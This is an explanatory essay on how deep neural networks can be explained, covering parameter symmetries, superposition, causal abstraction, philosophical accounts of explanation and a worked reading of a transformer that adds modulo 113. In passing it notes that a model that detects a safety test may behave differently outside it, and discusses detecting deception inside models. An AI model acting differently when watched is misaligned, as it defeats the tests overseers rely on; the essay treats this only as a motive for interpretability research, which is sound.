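# Explaining deep neural networks: what an explanation requires and which methods of analysis provide one

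## Why a trained network is hard to explain

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that takes in numbers encoding an input, such as an image or a sentence, multiplies and adds them in many layers, and returns numbers encoding an answer. The multipliers are the network's weights, or parameters. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of them, and nobody picks their values by hand. Developers design the training process that sets the weights, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

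Explaining a trained network can advance science, since a network that predicts protein structures may contain knowledge about proteins that no human has. It also helps with debugging, because an engineer who knows the cause of a failure can repair it. People also want assurance that increasingly capable systems are safe, and safety tests alone may not provide it, because a model that detects a test may behave differently outside it.

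### A small network

The smallest useful example has one input x, one hidden neuron and one output:

y = b · ReLU(a · x)

The neuron multiplies the input by its input weight a, then applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces a negative result with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. The output is the activation times the output weight b. The activation changes with the input, while the weights stay the same. With a = 2 and b = 3, an input of 5 gives an activation of 10 and an output of 30, while an input of −5 gives 0 for both.

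A realistic layer has thousands of neurons. Each neuron has one weight for every input and a bias, which is a constant it adds before the ReLU. If we collect the weights into matrices W₁ and W₂ and the biases into vectors k₁ and k₂, the two layers compute h = ReLU(W₁x + k₁) and y = W₂h + k₂. Without the ReLU, they would reduce to a single multiplication by the matrix W₂W₁ plus a constant, and stacking layers would gain nothing.

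Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Suppose the one-neuron network should return 6 when the input is 1, and let the loss be half the squared error, ½(ab − 6)². If the weights start at a = 1 and b = 3, the output is 3 and the loss is 4.5. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. Here it is −9 for a and −3 for b, so raising either weight lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the new weights are 1.9 and 3.3, the output is 6.27, and the loss falls to about 0.04.

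A language model trains in the same way on a harder task, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The procedure doesn't specify how the network should arrive at its predictions, so training can produce any weights that lower the loss, including some that no designer would choose. Sharkey and colleagues mention, for example, image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

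### The transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one long vector of numbers for each token in the text. This vector is the residual stream, and each layer changes it by addition, in two steps:

h′ = h + Attention(h)
h(next) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions in the text. A layer has several attention heads, and each head multiplies the vector at every position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The head scores a pair of positions by multiplying the query of one with the key of the other, entry by entry, and adding up the results. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one (scores of 2 and 0 become shares of 0.88 and 0.12). The head then averages the values, weighted by these shares, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

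The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is the small network described above. It has a wide hidden layer and processes each position separately. In a transformer, "neuron" means one hidden unit of an MLP.

The residual stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vectors and everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) treats this as central to the study of transformers because it lets an analyst split a result into contributions from individual parts. These contributions are not independent, however, because what a late layer adds depends on what earlier layers added. The equations also leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each step.

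ReLU acts on each hidden unit of an MLP separately, which makes single neurons natural to study. No operation singles out individual coordinates of the residual stream in this way. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the outputs unchanged, so a single coordinate should have no particular meaning. Yet some coordinates do stand out in trained models. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a study from Anthropic, tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each coordinate separately.

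### Many sets of weights, one function

Anyone with a copy of a network can print out every weight. The difficulty begins with asking what one of the printed numbers means.

If the neuron with input weight 2 and output weight 3 has these weights replaced with 4 and 1.5, an input of 5 gives an activation of 20 instead of 10, but the output is still 20 × 1.5 = 30. Negative inputs still give zero, so the two networks give the same output for every input. More generally, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive factor c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their weights, also leaves it unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d free scaling factors and d! orderings for a layer of d neurons, which means 3,628,800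 orderings for ten neurons.

Under known conditions, two networks that use tanh, an S-shaped activation function, and compute the same function have the same weights up to reordering and flips of sign. In ReLU networks, the weights can differ in other ways without changing the function, as Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. For example, a neuron with input weight 0 and bias 0 always outputs zero, and so does one with input weight 0 and bias −1, but no rescaling or reordering turns one into the other.

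Some rescalings of a transformer's weights also leave its function exactly unchanged, and *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) lists them. MLPs with ReLU allow such rescalings, but MLPs with GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU, do not, because doubling GELU's input does not exactly double its output. SwiGLU, a more recent design with two parallel paths, allows rescaling along one of them. In attention, doubling a head's query matrix and halving its key matrix leaves the scores unchanged, because they depend only on the product of the two. Zhao and colleagues show that in the standard form of attention, any invertible matrix can replace the factor of 2 if its inverse compensates in the key matrix.

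These freedoms matter because many methods depend on the weights, so their results can change while the function does not. Suppose the target for input 1 is 7, and both versions of the small network output 6. In the network with weights 2 and 3, the gradients are −3 for the input weight and −2 for the output weight. In the network with weights 4 and 1.5, they are −1.5 and −4. An analyst who ranks weights by the size of their gradients will call the input weight more important in the first network and the output weight more important in the second. After one training step of size 0.1, the outputs also differ, with the first network giving 7.36 and the second about 7.89.

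The effect also occurs outside toy cases. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, rescaled the attention heads of trained models, checked that the predictions stayed the same, and ranked the heads by gradient before and after. Across 66 such audits on language classifiers, the two top-three lists shared a median of one head. In the most extreme case, Kim removed 22 heads from a sentiment classifier, once using each ranking. The two selections differed in only four heads, but the resulting models scored 50.92% and 94.84%.

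Activations have the same problem. The rescaled neuron has an activation of 20 where the original had 10, and larger changes are easy to make, because a neuron whose output weight is zero adds to the pattern of internal activity without affecting the answer. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, compared networks with one hidden layer by how similar the internal activity is for each pair of inputs, a standard measure in neuroscience. These similarity patterns could be nearly uncorrelated when two networks computed exactly the same function, and highly correlated when they computed different ones. The ambiguity grows with the number of spare neurons. Under certain conditions, however, choosing the version of the network with the smallest weights leaves a single pattern, in which each feature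 counts in proportion to what it contributes to the output.

### Matrices and curvature

Rescaling preserves the product of the weights, such as 2 × 3 = 6 in the small network or the product of the query and key matrices in an attention head. This is one reason analysts study whole matrices, and they repeatedly use three pieces of standard mathematics to do so.

The singular value decomposition describes any matrix by a set of perpendicular input directions, which the matrix sends to perpendicular output directions, and the factor by which it stretches each one. These factors are the singular values. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (1, 0) sends the input (0, 1) to (2, 0), a stretch of 2, and the input (1, 0) to (0, 1), a stretch of 1, so its singular values are 2 and 1. The decomposition also splits the matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, one per singular value. The outputs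 of a rank-one matrix all lie along a single line. In this example, the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) corresponds to the singular value 2, and the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0) corresponds to the singular value 1. Dropping the second leaves the best rank-one approximation of the original matrix. The ordered list of singular values, called the spectrum, shows whether a few directions account for most of a matrix's effect or many contribute.

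An eigenvector of a square matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the stretch factor is its eigenvalue. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. The matrix leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. Most other directions turn; for example, (1, 0) becomes (2, 1).

The Hessian applies this idea to the loss. The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current weights, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, measures how quickly that slope changes as the weights change. In the one-neuron network with weights 2 and 3, input 1 and target 6, the loss and its slope are both zero. The Hessian has rows (9, 6) and (6, 4), with eigenvalues 13 and 0. Along the first eigenvector, (3, 2), both weights increase and the loss rises steeply. A step of length 0.1 raises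 it by roughly ½ × 13 × 0.1², or 0.065. The loss hardly changes along the second eigenvector, (2, −3), where the input weight increases and the output weight decreases.

That flat direction is the rescaling from before. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that any local analysis of the raw weights of such a network includes directions along which the function does not change. A flat direction may therefore reflect only how the network is written down, not the task. Steepness can also depend on how the network is written down. Changing the weights to 4 and 1.5 leaves the function identical but raises the larger eigenvalue from 13 to 18.25.

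Size is another obstacle. The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has a billion times a billion entries, so in practice researchers use approximations such as K-FAC, which estimates the Hessian layer by layer.

### Neurons with several meanings

Another way to study a network is ablation, which means removing or silencing a part, such as a neuron or an attention head, and running the network again to see what changes. If a network outputs 35 on some input, with 30 arriving through one neuron and 5 through another, setting the first neuron's activation to zero lowers the output to 5. The drop of 30 measures what that neuron contributed on that input. But if a neuron's activation normally stays near 10, setting it to zero puts the network into a state it would not otherwise reach. Researchers therefore sometimes use the neuron's average activation, or its activation on a different input,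 which is often a fairer substitute. Redundancy can also hide a part's role, since ablating one of two interchangeable neurons may change nothing.

Ablation shows that a neuron matters. To learn what it stands for, researchers look at the inputs that activate it strongly, and for some neurons the answer is clear. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves at particular angles. It also describes a neuron in the same network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share some subtle property, the researchers generated images that activate the neuron strongly. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no shared feature.

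A polysemantic neuron responds to things that seem unrelated. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron's activation affect the network's behaviour towards each of those things. Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret even when the scale is fixed. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight represents 25 possible connections that can't be considered individually.

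A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap. In this account, each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, called a feature. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, but three features fit if they point 120 degrees apart: A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87). When only A is present, measuring the activations along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which recovers A exactly. When A and B are both present, the measurement for each is only 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well only if features rarely occur together. Neither coordinate corresponds to a single feature. The second, for example, rises with B and falls with C.

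Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small trained networks can represent more features than they have dimensions when the features are sparse, meaning seldom present. One of these networks had to represent five features in two dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the regime as one with far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. Researchers still dispute whether large language models work this way.

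### Explaining an output and analysing the parts

Much of the work called explanation starts from one output and tries to identify which parts of the input mattered, without addressing these internal questions. A common tool is the heat map, or saliency map, which colours each pixel of an image by how strongly a small change there would change the output. Such a map could highlight the fingers and so reveal what the fish classifier relies on, but it would not show how the network gets from fingers to "fish".

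Kim points out that heat maps based on the plain gradient of the output have an advantage over measurements at the weights. They depend only on the function the network computes, so rescaling the weights without changing that function cannot alter them. In the small network, the output changes by 6 for each unit of positive input whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 4 and 1.5. This is also a limitation, because two networks that compute the same function through different internal computations always produce the same map. Barez and colleagues report that other kinds of heat map have different faults. Different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and some maps are insensitive to the network's parameters, a serious defect if they are meant to explain what the network has learned.

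According to Sharkey and colleagues, heat maps and related methods are used to explain why a model made a particular decision, while mechanistic interpretability is used to explain how the model solves a general class of problems. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's own parts and how they work together. The term "post-hoc" can obscure this difference. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, apply it to mechanistic interpretability too, because the analysis takes place after training, even though it aims to explain the computation rather than a single output.

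Internal methods either observe the network, for example by inspecting weights or recording activations, or intervene on it, for example by ablation. A neuron may be active every time a model gives a certain answer and still have no influence on that answer, and only an intervention can reveal this.

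## Competing notions of what counts as an explanation

Suppose a network takes in three digits and returns their sum, so that 1, 2 and 3 give 6. One way to explain the 6 is to print out every multiplication and addition the network performed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that this printout is a formal proof of the answer, and that every network has one. But hardly anyone would learn anything from it, and researchers disagree about what should replace it.

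### Regularities that predict behaviour

The simplest replacement is a rule, such as "this network returns the sum of its inputs". Philosophers have built accounts of explanation on such rules. In the statistical account, X explains Y if learning X changes the probability of Y. Hempel and Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that an explanation is a sound deduction from a general law, such as the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure. Rules like these are practical because anyone can test them without examining the network's internals. If the network takes three digits as input, there are only 1,000 possible inputs, so a person could check them all.

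Most networks have far too many possible inputs to test them all, and a rule that held on the tested ones can fail elsewhere. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers could not have foreseen this error through ordinary reliability testing, but it became easy to explain and predict once they knew that some of CLIP's neurons respond both to images and to text. Correlations also mislead about causes. For example, ice cream sales may rise on days with shark attacks, but only because hot weather brings people to the beach.

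Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reply that studying behaviour complements studying mechanisms. Odd errors and edge cases reveal what needs explaining, and they can rule out an algorithm that would have failed in a different way. On this view, regularities in behaviour are evidence for an explanation and a check on it, even where they are not explanations themselves.

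### Parts and their organisation

Biologists explain how a heart pumps blood by describing its chambers, valves and muscles and how they work together. Kästner and Crook want to explain neural networks the same way, as does Rabiza (2024) in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*. The method is to break a task into subtasks (decomposition), assign each subtask to a part of the network (localization), and then rebuild the whole from the parts (recomposition).

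Both works rely on the study of curve detectors in InceptionV1 by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues. The researchers traced the connections of these neurons back through five layers and found that detectors of simple striped patterns feed detectors of lines and rough curves, which in turn feed the curve detectors. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences describe it. To test whether the neurons recognised curves in general or only particular curved objects, the researchers showed them artificial curves and found that fill and colour made no difference. One of them then followed the description to set the weights of an empty network by hand, and the resulting detectors responded much like the trained ones. This is good evidence that the description contains enough to build a working curve detector, but weaker evidence that the trained network does nothing else.

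Critics doubt that this can scale, because networks are very large (GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had 175 billion parameters) and may use concepts that people have no words for. Kästner and Crook answer that patterns recur within a network, so nobody needs to inspect every parameter, and that scientists regularly invent new concepts. Both answers are reasonable, but the curve detectors don't test the second, because people already had the word "curve".

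Rabiza considers the more philosophical objection that a strict mechanist wants every causally relevant part described, including the physical ones, whereas a neural network is mathematics that can run on many kinds of hardware. Rabiza replies by calling the resulting explanation a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately leaves out the hardware. This seems enough for most purposes, since people usually want to know why the computation gives a certain answer, not how the electrons move.

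### Causal abstraction

A plausible explanation of what a network's parts do can still be wrong. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) therefore look for a precise condition under which a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network.

A person adding three digits might compute S = x + y and then S + z. To claim that a neural network does the same, a researcher needs an alignment. This assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons and gives a rule for translating the group's activations into the variable's value. The groups cannot overlap, and the researcher can ignore neurons that belong to no group. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if every intervention on a variable in the algorithm has a counterpart in the network with the same effect.

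Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, test this with interchange interventions:

1. Run the network on 4, 5 and 6, and record the activations of the neurons aligned with S. If the hypothesis is right, they encode 9.
2. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but overwrite those neurons with the recorded activations.
3. Make the same change in the algorithm. S becomes 9, so the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12.
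4. Compare the network's output with 12.

One match is weak evidence, because the network would also return 12 if the neurons encoded y + z instead, by adding 1 to 11. Replacing 4, 5 and 6 with 4, 5 and 9 separates the two hypotheses, because the output should still be 12 under the original hypothesis but 15 under the alternative. The definition requires a match for every pair of inputs, a million pairs in this small example, and a similar test for the neurons that carry z.

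For larger networks, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) equates 100% accuracy with exact abstraction and anything less with approximate abstraction. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies the measure to GPT-2-small, a language model trained for the study to add three numbers from 1 to 10. It compares five hypotheses at each layer: no numbers have been summed yet, one of the three possible pairs has been summed, or all three numbers have been summed. It uses this example to show the problems with an abstraction that is only partly faithful.

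The method's great strength is that it measures causes. A common alternative trains a small classifier, called a probe, to read a quantity such as x + y from the activations. A probe can succeed even if the network never uses that quantity. In the 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues also examined two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A network based on the language model BERT reached 88% on a hard test, and swaps showed that it partly followed the tree-shaped algorithm that produces the correct answers. An older type of network scored 46% and showed no such structure.

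The requirement that groups of neurons not overlap is a problem when concepts are spread over many neurons. Suppose two neurons store two yes-or-no values, but rotated by 20 degrees, so that each neuron holds a mixture of both. The 2023 version of the theory lets the researcher rotate the coordinates back before intervening. But with this extra freedom, an alignment of unlimited complexity can satisfy the definition trivially, as a proof discussed in a later section shows. The definition must also require simplicity, because otherwise the network would count as a good explanation of itself.

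### How the network came about

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that researchers should stop looking for the explanation of a network in its trained weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students understand those lines. After training, the network has millions of weights that nobody understands.

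They argue that meaningful understanding requires compactness. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go, despite a long tradition of instruction books. A network that recognises objects must also learn many separate facts that no short rule generates, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. By contrast, the learning rule, the architecture and the loss fit on a few pages, and an engineer can use them to build new systems.

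But a training recipe does not specify what the network learned. Someone who knew only the recipe for the fish classifier in the previous section could not tell whether the classifier relied on fingers. Lillicrap and Kording could answer that no compact description of the trained network exists, although they allow that someone may eventually find one. The 2021 study of causal abstraction presents its results as a direct answer to such pessimism, and the curve detectors are also a counterexample, though a small one.

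*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) adds evidence from grokking, in which a network seems only to memorise its training data for a long time and then abruptly starts to generalise. The network typically becomes simpler as this happens, as if it had replaced a list of examples with a rule. Learning can therefore make a network more compressible, but this doesn't show that a model with millions of unrelated facts can be compressed into something readable, which was Lillicrap and Kording's main concern.

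*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious programme, learning mechanics, which also starts from training but looks for laws. Its basic equation of motion is the gradient descent step from the previous section. Researchers can record every quantity in that equation, so Simon, Kunin and colleagues see the obstacle as complexity rather than hidden information. They propose to predict coarse statistics, as physicists do for gases instead of following every particle.

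Simon and colleagues see five signs that such a theory is emerging. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. Taking a limit, such as infinite width, makes other problems tractable. Simple empirical laws describe quantities such as test performance. Researchers can separate the effects of many training settings from the rest of the process. Similar phenomena appear in very different networks. Laws relating performance to scale already help developers allocate computing power. The finished theory should follow from the basic description of training, make quantitative predictions and include the conditions under which it breaks down.

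Lillicrap and Kording had warned against comparing brains to gases. Gas atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose the effects of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and shaped by a lifetime of experience. Trained weights look more like brain cells. Simon and colleagues avoid the problem by not trying to describe everything, noting that a map as detailed as the world would be of little use. This works for averages, but a law that predicts a model's loss will not show whether the model identifies fish by the fingers holding them. Simon and colleagues accept this division of labour and want learning mechanics to be the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability its biology. Singular learning theory, discussed in a later section, is an attempt to connect the two by linking the geometry of the loss to changes inside the network.

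### Compression and the user's purpose

Ayonrinde and Jaburi share the view that understanding and compression are linked. For example, an ideal pendulum's equation and starting position can replace an endless table of its later positions, and also predict positions nobody has measured. A purely random table has no shorter description and contains nothing to understand.

A zip file is shorter than the original but usually harder to understand, so not every compression is an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi sensibly reply that explanations are the compressions that help someone understand, but they thereby concede that being short is not enough. Researchers must also decide how to measure shortness. They can count the things an explanation mentions, the bits needed to write it down, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025)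 reports that this choice matters for sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few active items from a large learned dictionary. Counting bits instead of active items helped prevent the dictionary from splitting one concept into many needless variants.

If an explanation has to help someone, what counts as one depends on who that person is and what they want to do. Kästner and Crook treat opacity as relative to an agent's knowledge and interests. Rabiza notes that a developer looking for a bug needs low-level detail, while a short list of factors may serve a layperson better. The precision needed also depends on the aim, since roughly steering a model requires less than guaranteeing its safety.

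An explanation can serve its user and still be false. For example, a bank customer might be satisfied with an invented reason for a refused loan. The purpose of an explanation should therefore determine the question and the level of detail, while experiments on the network should determine whether the answer is true. Williams and colleagues take a similar position, which philosophers call explanatory pluralism. They see no reason to assume that a network has one true decomposition, just as biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which level is the real one. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

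### Do networks contain explanations?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine several of these ideas when they define the explanations that belong to mechanistic interpretability as those that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A "model-level" explanation concerns the network itself and not the software around it, such as the method for choosing the next word or the tools a chatbot can call. Such an explanation is limited because people interact with whole systems, and explaining any single network may not explain how a group of cooperating agents behaves. An "ontic" explanation refers to things that really exist in the network. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" describes a cause and an effect, but it is not ontic because there is no aether.

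A causal-mechanistic explanation gives an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten" names something real but gives no steps. This condition also excludes explanations by purpose ("the heart exists to pump blood") and explanations that only cite a law ("metals expand when heated"). A mechanistic explanation of the expansion is that heated atoms vibrate more and so move further apart. An explanation is falsifiable if it makes predictions that a test could refute.

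The definition rests on a bolder claim, that trained networks already contain explanations of their own behaviour and that researchers can extract them. The ideal explanation describes the computation in terms of the structures the network has learned. A researcher's account is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that it correctly predicts the network's activations at each layer, not just its final outputs.

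To support the claim, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a classic argument from the philosophy of science. Scientific theories make remarkably accurate new predictions, which would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. Networks also predict new data remarkably well, so their internal structures probably correspond to something in the world. The same argument applies to a researcher's account of a network. When the account correctly predicts activations layer by layer and the effects of interventions, its success would be a miracle if it had nothing to do with the network's actual computation.

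The second application is more convincing because it describes a demanding test that a wrong account would probably fail. The first shows less than it seems to, because a fish classifier that relies on fingers also predicts well on photographs of anglers. The regularity it has learned is real but isn't about fish. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that networks sometimes memorise answers or use a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

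A structure may also exist that people cannot understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call concepts that a network relies on and humans cannot grasp "alien concepts". They conjecture that there are no important ones, but do not argue for this. They also hold that the ideal explanation is unique, but *Evaluating Explanations* opens with a case in which two research teams gave seemingly valid but contradictory explanations of the same model. At most one can be right as it stands, and predictive success did not settle which. The claim is therefore plausible for networks that have learned a general rule, but researchers have to establish it case by case.

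### Choosing between explanations

To address such conflicts, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a framework of explanatory virtues, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They take accuracy and precision from Bayesian philosophy, and consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness from Thomas Kuhn. They also adopt the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, and the appeal to general laws from Hempel's tradition.

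Several virtues have a mathematical definition. Accuracy is P(data | E), the probability that explanation E gives to the data its author had, and fruitfulness is the same probability for new data. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves

log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) measures its complexity. Suppose that adding an exception raises the first term by 2 bits but takes 5 bits to state. The score falls by 3, so the exception is a patch and not an improvement. Co-explanation rewards an account for connecting observations. If an account implies that two neurons are always on together or off together, with equal chances, it gives "both on" a probability of ½, whereas treating the neurons separately gives ¼.

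Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. They find that simplicity, co-explanation, unification and general laws receive too little attention in current methods. Studies of circuits, for example, usually treat each behaviour separately even when two behaviours share parts. Compact proofs, which the next section explains, do best overall. The framework doesn't produce a single ranking, because accuracy and simplicity often conflict and the field has not agreed on how to measure simplicity.

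Williams and colleagues argue that the field needs philosophers because of unresolved questions like this. They discuss how to divide a network into parts, what a "feature" is, and how to detect deception. Researchers use "feature" both for a pattern inside the network and for the thing in the world that the pattern represents, and confusing the two makes it unclear what an experiment has found. Deception, in the standard philosophical sense, involves an intention to cause a false belief, so detecting it by looking inside a model requires some account of what a model's intentions and beliefs would be.

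One objection is that interpretability researchers can do this conceptual work themselves. Williams and colleagues respond with the example of early studies that trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and described this as reading a model's beliefs. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann showed that such probes generalised poorly, and argued that a belief must also influence what the system does. Later researchers built better datasets and used interventions to test for that influence. Conceptual criticism can therefore improve experiments, but part of this criticism was itself experimental, and none of it required professional philosophers.

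### Five questions for every case

The competing notions lead to five questions that apply to any analysis of a network:

1. **What exactly is explained?** It could be one output, a skill, a stage of training or the whole network. An answer to one of these can easily pass for an answer to another.
2. **Is the account faithful?** It should match the network's internal computation, preferably under interventions, and not only its outputs.
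3. **Does it predict new behaviour?** The strongest support comes from inputs or changes to the network that played no part in forming the account.
4. **Is it the only account that fits?** If others pass the same tests, researchers need a stated reason for preferring one, such as simplicity.
5. **Can a person use it?** Someone with a definite purpose, such as repairing a fault or judging whether a model is safe, should be able to do something with the account that they could not do without it.

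## A network that adds on a clock face: weights read in full

The five questions are easiest to ask about a small network with a simple task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113. Hours on a clock add the same way modulo 12, so four hours after 11 o'clock is 3 o'clock.

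The transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It received two numbers and an equals sign and returned a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible ordered pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

The network soon answered every training pair correctly but failed on most of the others. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed jump is an example of grokking. In these experiments, it occurred only when training included weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, or some other form of regularisation.

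### Waves in the weights

Nanda and colleagues noticed that activations throughout the network rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased, so they applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. A list of 113 numbers can contain 56 different frequencies, where frequency k completes k cycles over the list. Random weights would contain all 56 in similar amounts. The embedding matrix, which turns each input number into a vector, contained noticeable amounts of only six, and the rest of the network used five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

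Each frequency arranges the 113 numbers around a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and a full turn leads back to the start, just as modular addition does. The researchers concluded that the network worked as follows:

1. The embedding matrix turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) for each key frequency.
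2. The attention heads and the MLP combine them according to two trigonometric identities:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
4. The score of c is the sum of these cosines over the five frequencies.

Step 3 is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the weights can store. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Attention can do this because a head multiplies values by shares, and it computes both from the input. According to Nanda and colleagues, two of the four heads formed such products, each at a single frequency, and the other two mainly amplified the waves.

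### Adding 100 and 50

The sum of 100 and 50 is 150, which leaves 37 after subtracting 113. At frequency 14, each step from one number to the next is an angle of about 44.6 degrees. Ignoring full turns, 100 sits at 140.2 degrees and 50 at 70.1 degrees. The identities give

cos(w(a+b)) = (−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940) = −0.864
sin(w(a+b)) = (0.640)(0.341) + (−0.768)(0.940) = −0.504

These are the coordinates of the angle 210.3 degrees, which is 37's position on the circle. Step 3 therefore gives 37 a score of (−0.864)² + (−0.504)² = 1, the largest value a cosine can have. 37 also scores 1 at each of the other four frequencies, for a total of 5. Because 113 is prime, no other number has the same position as 37 on any of the circles, and every other answer scores less.

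One frequency would be enough in principle, but the correct answer would win by only a tiny margin. The number 45 is eight steps from 37, and at frequency 14 eight steps are almost a full turn, so 45 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, however, 45 is nearly opposite 37. The table shows the scores when all five frequencies count equally.

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
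| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The next-highest scores go to 53 and 21, sixteen steps from 37 on either side. The trained network gave the frequencies unequal weights, but 37 scores highest with any positive weights because all five cosines peak there.

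### Removing the frequencies

The trained network had a test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, so it assigned almost all of the probability to the correct answers. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the removed part was not a second method of adding that the explanation had missed.

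The neurons' activations also fit the explanation, which implies that the output weights use only ten directions in them, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency, and replacing their activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3%.

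Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies each. The frequencies differed between networks, so the account predicts which algorithm a new network will use but not which frequencies.

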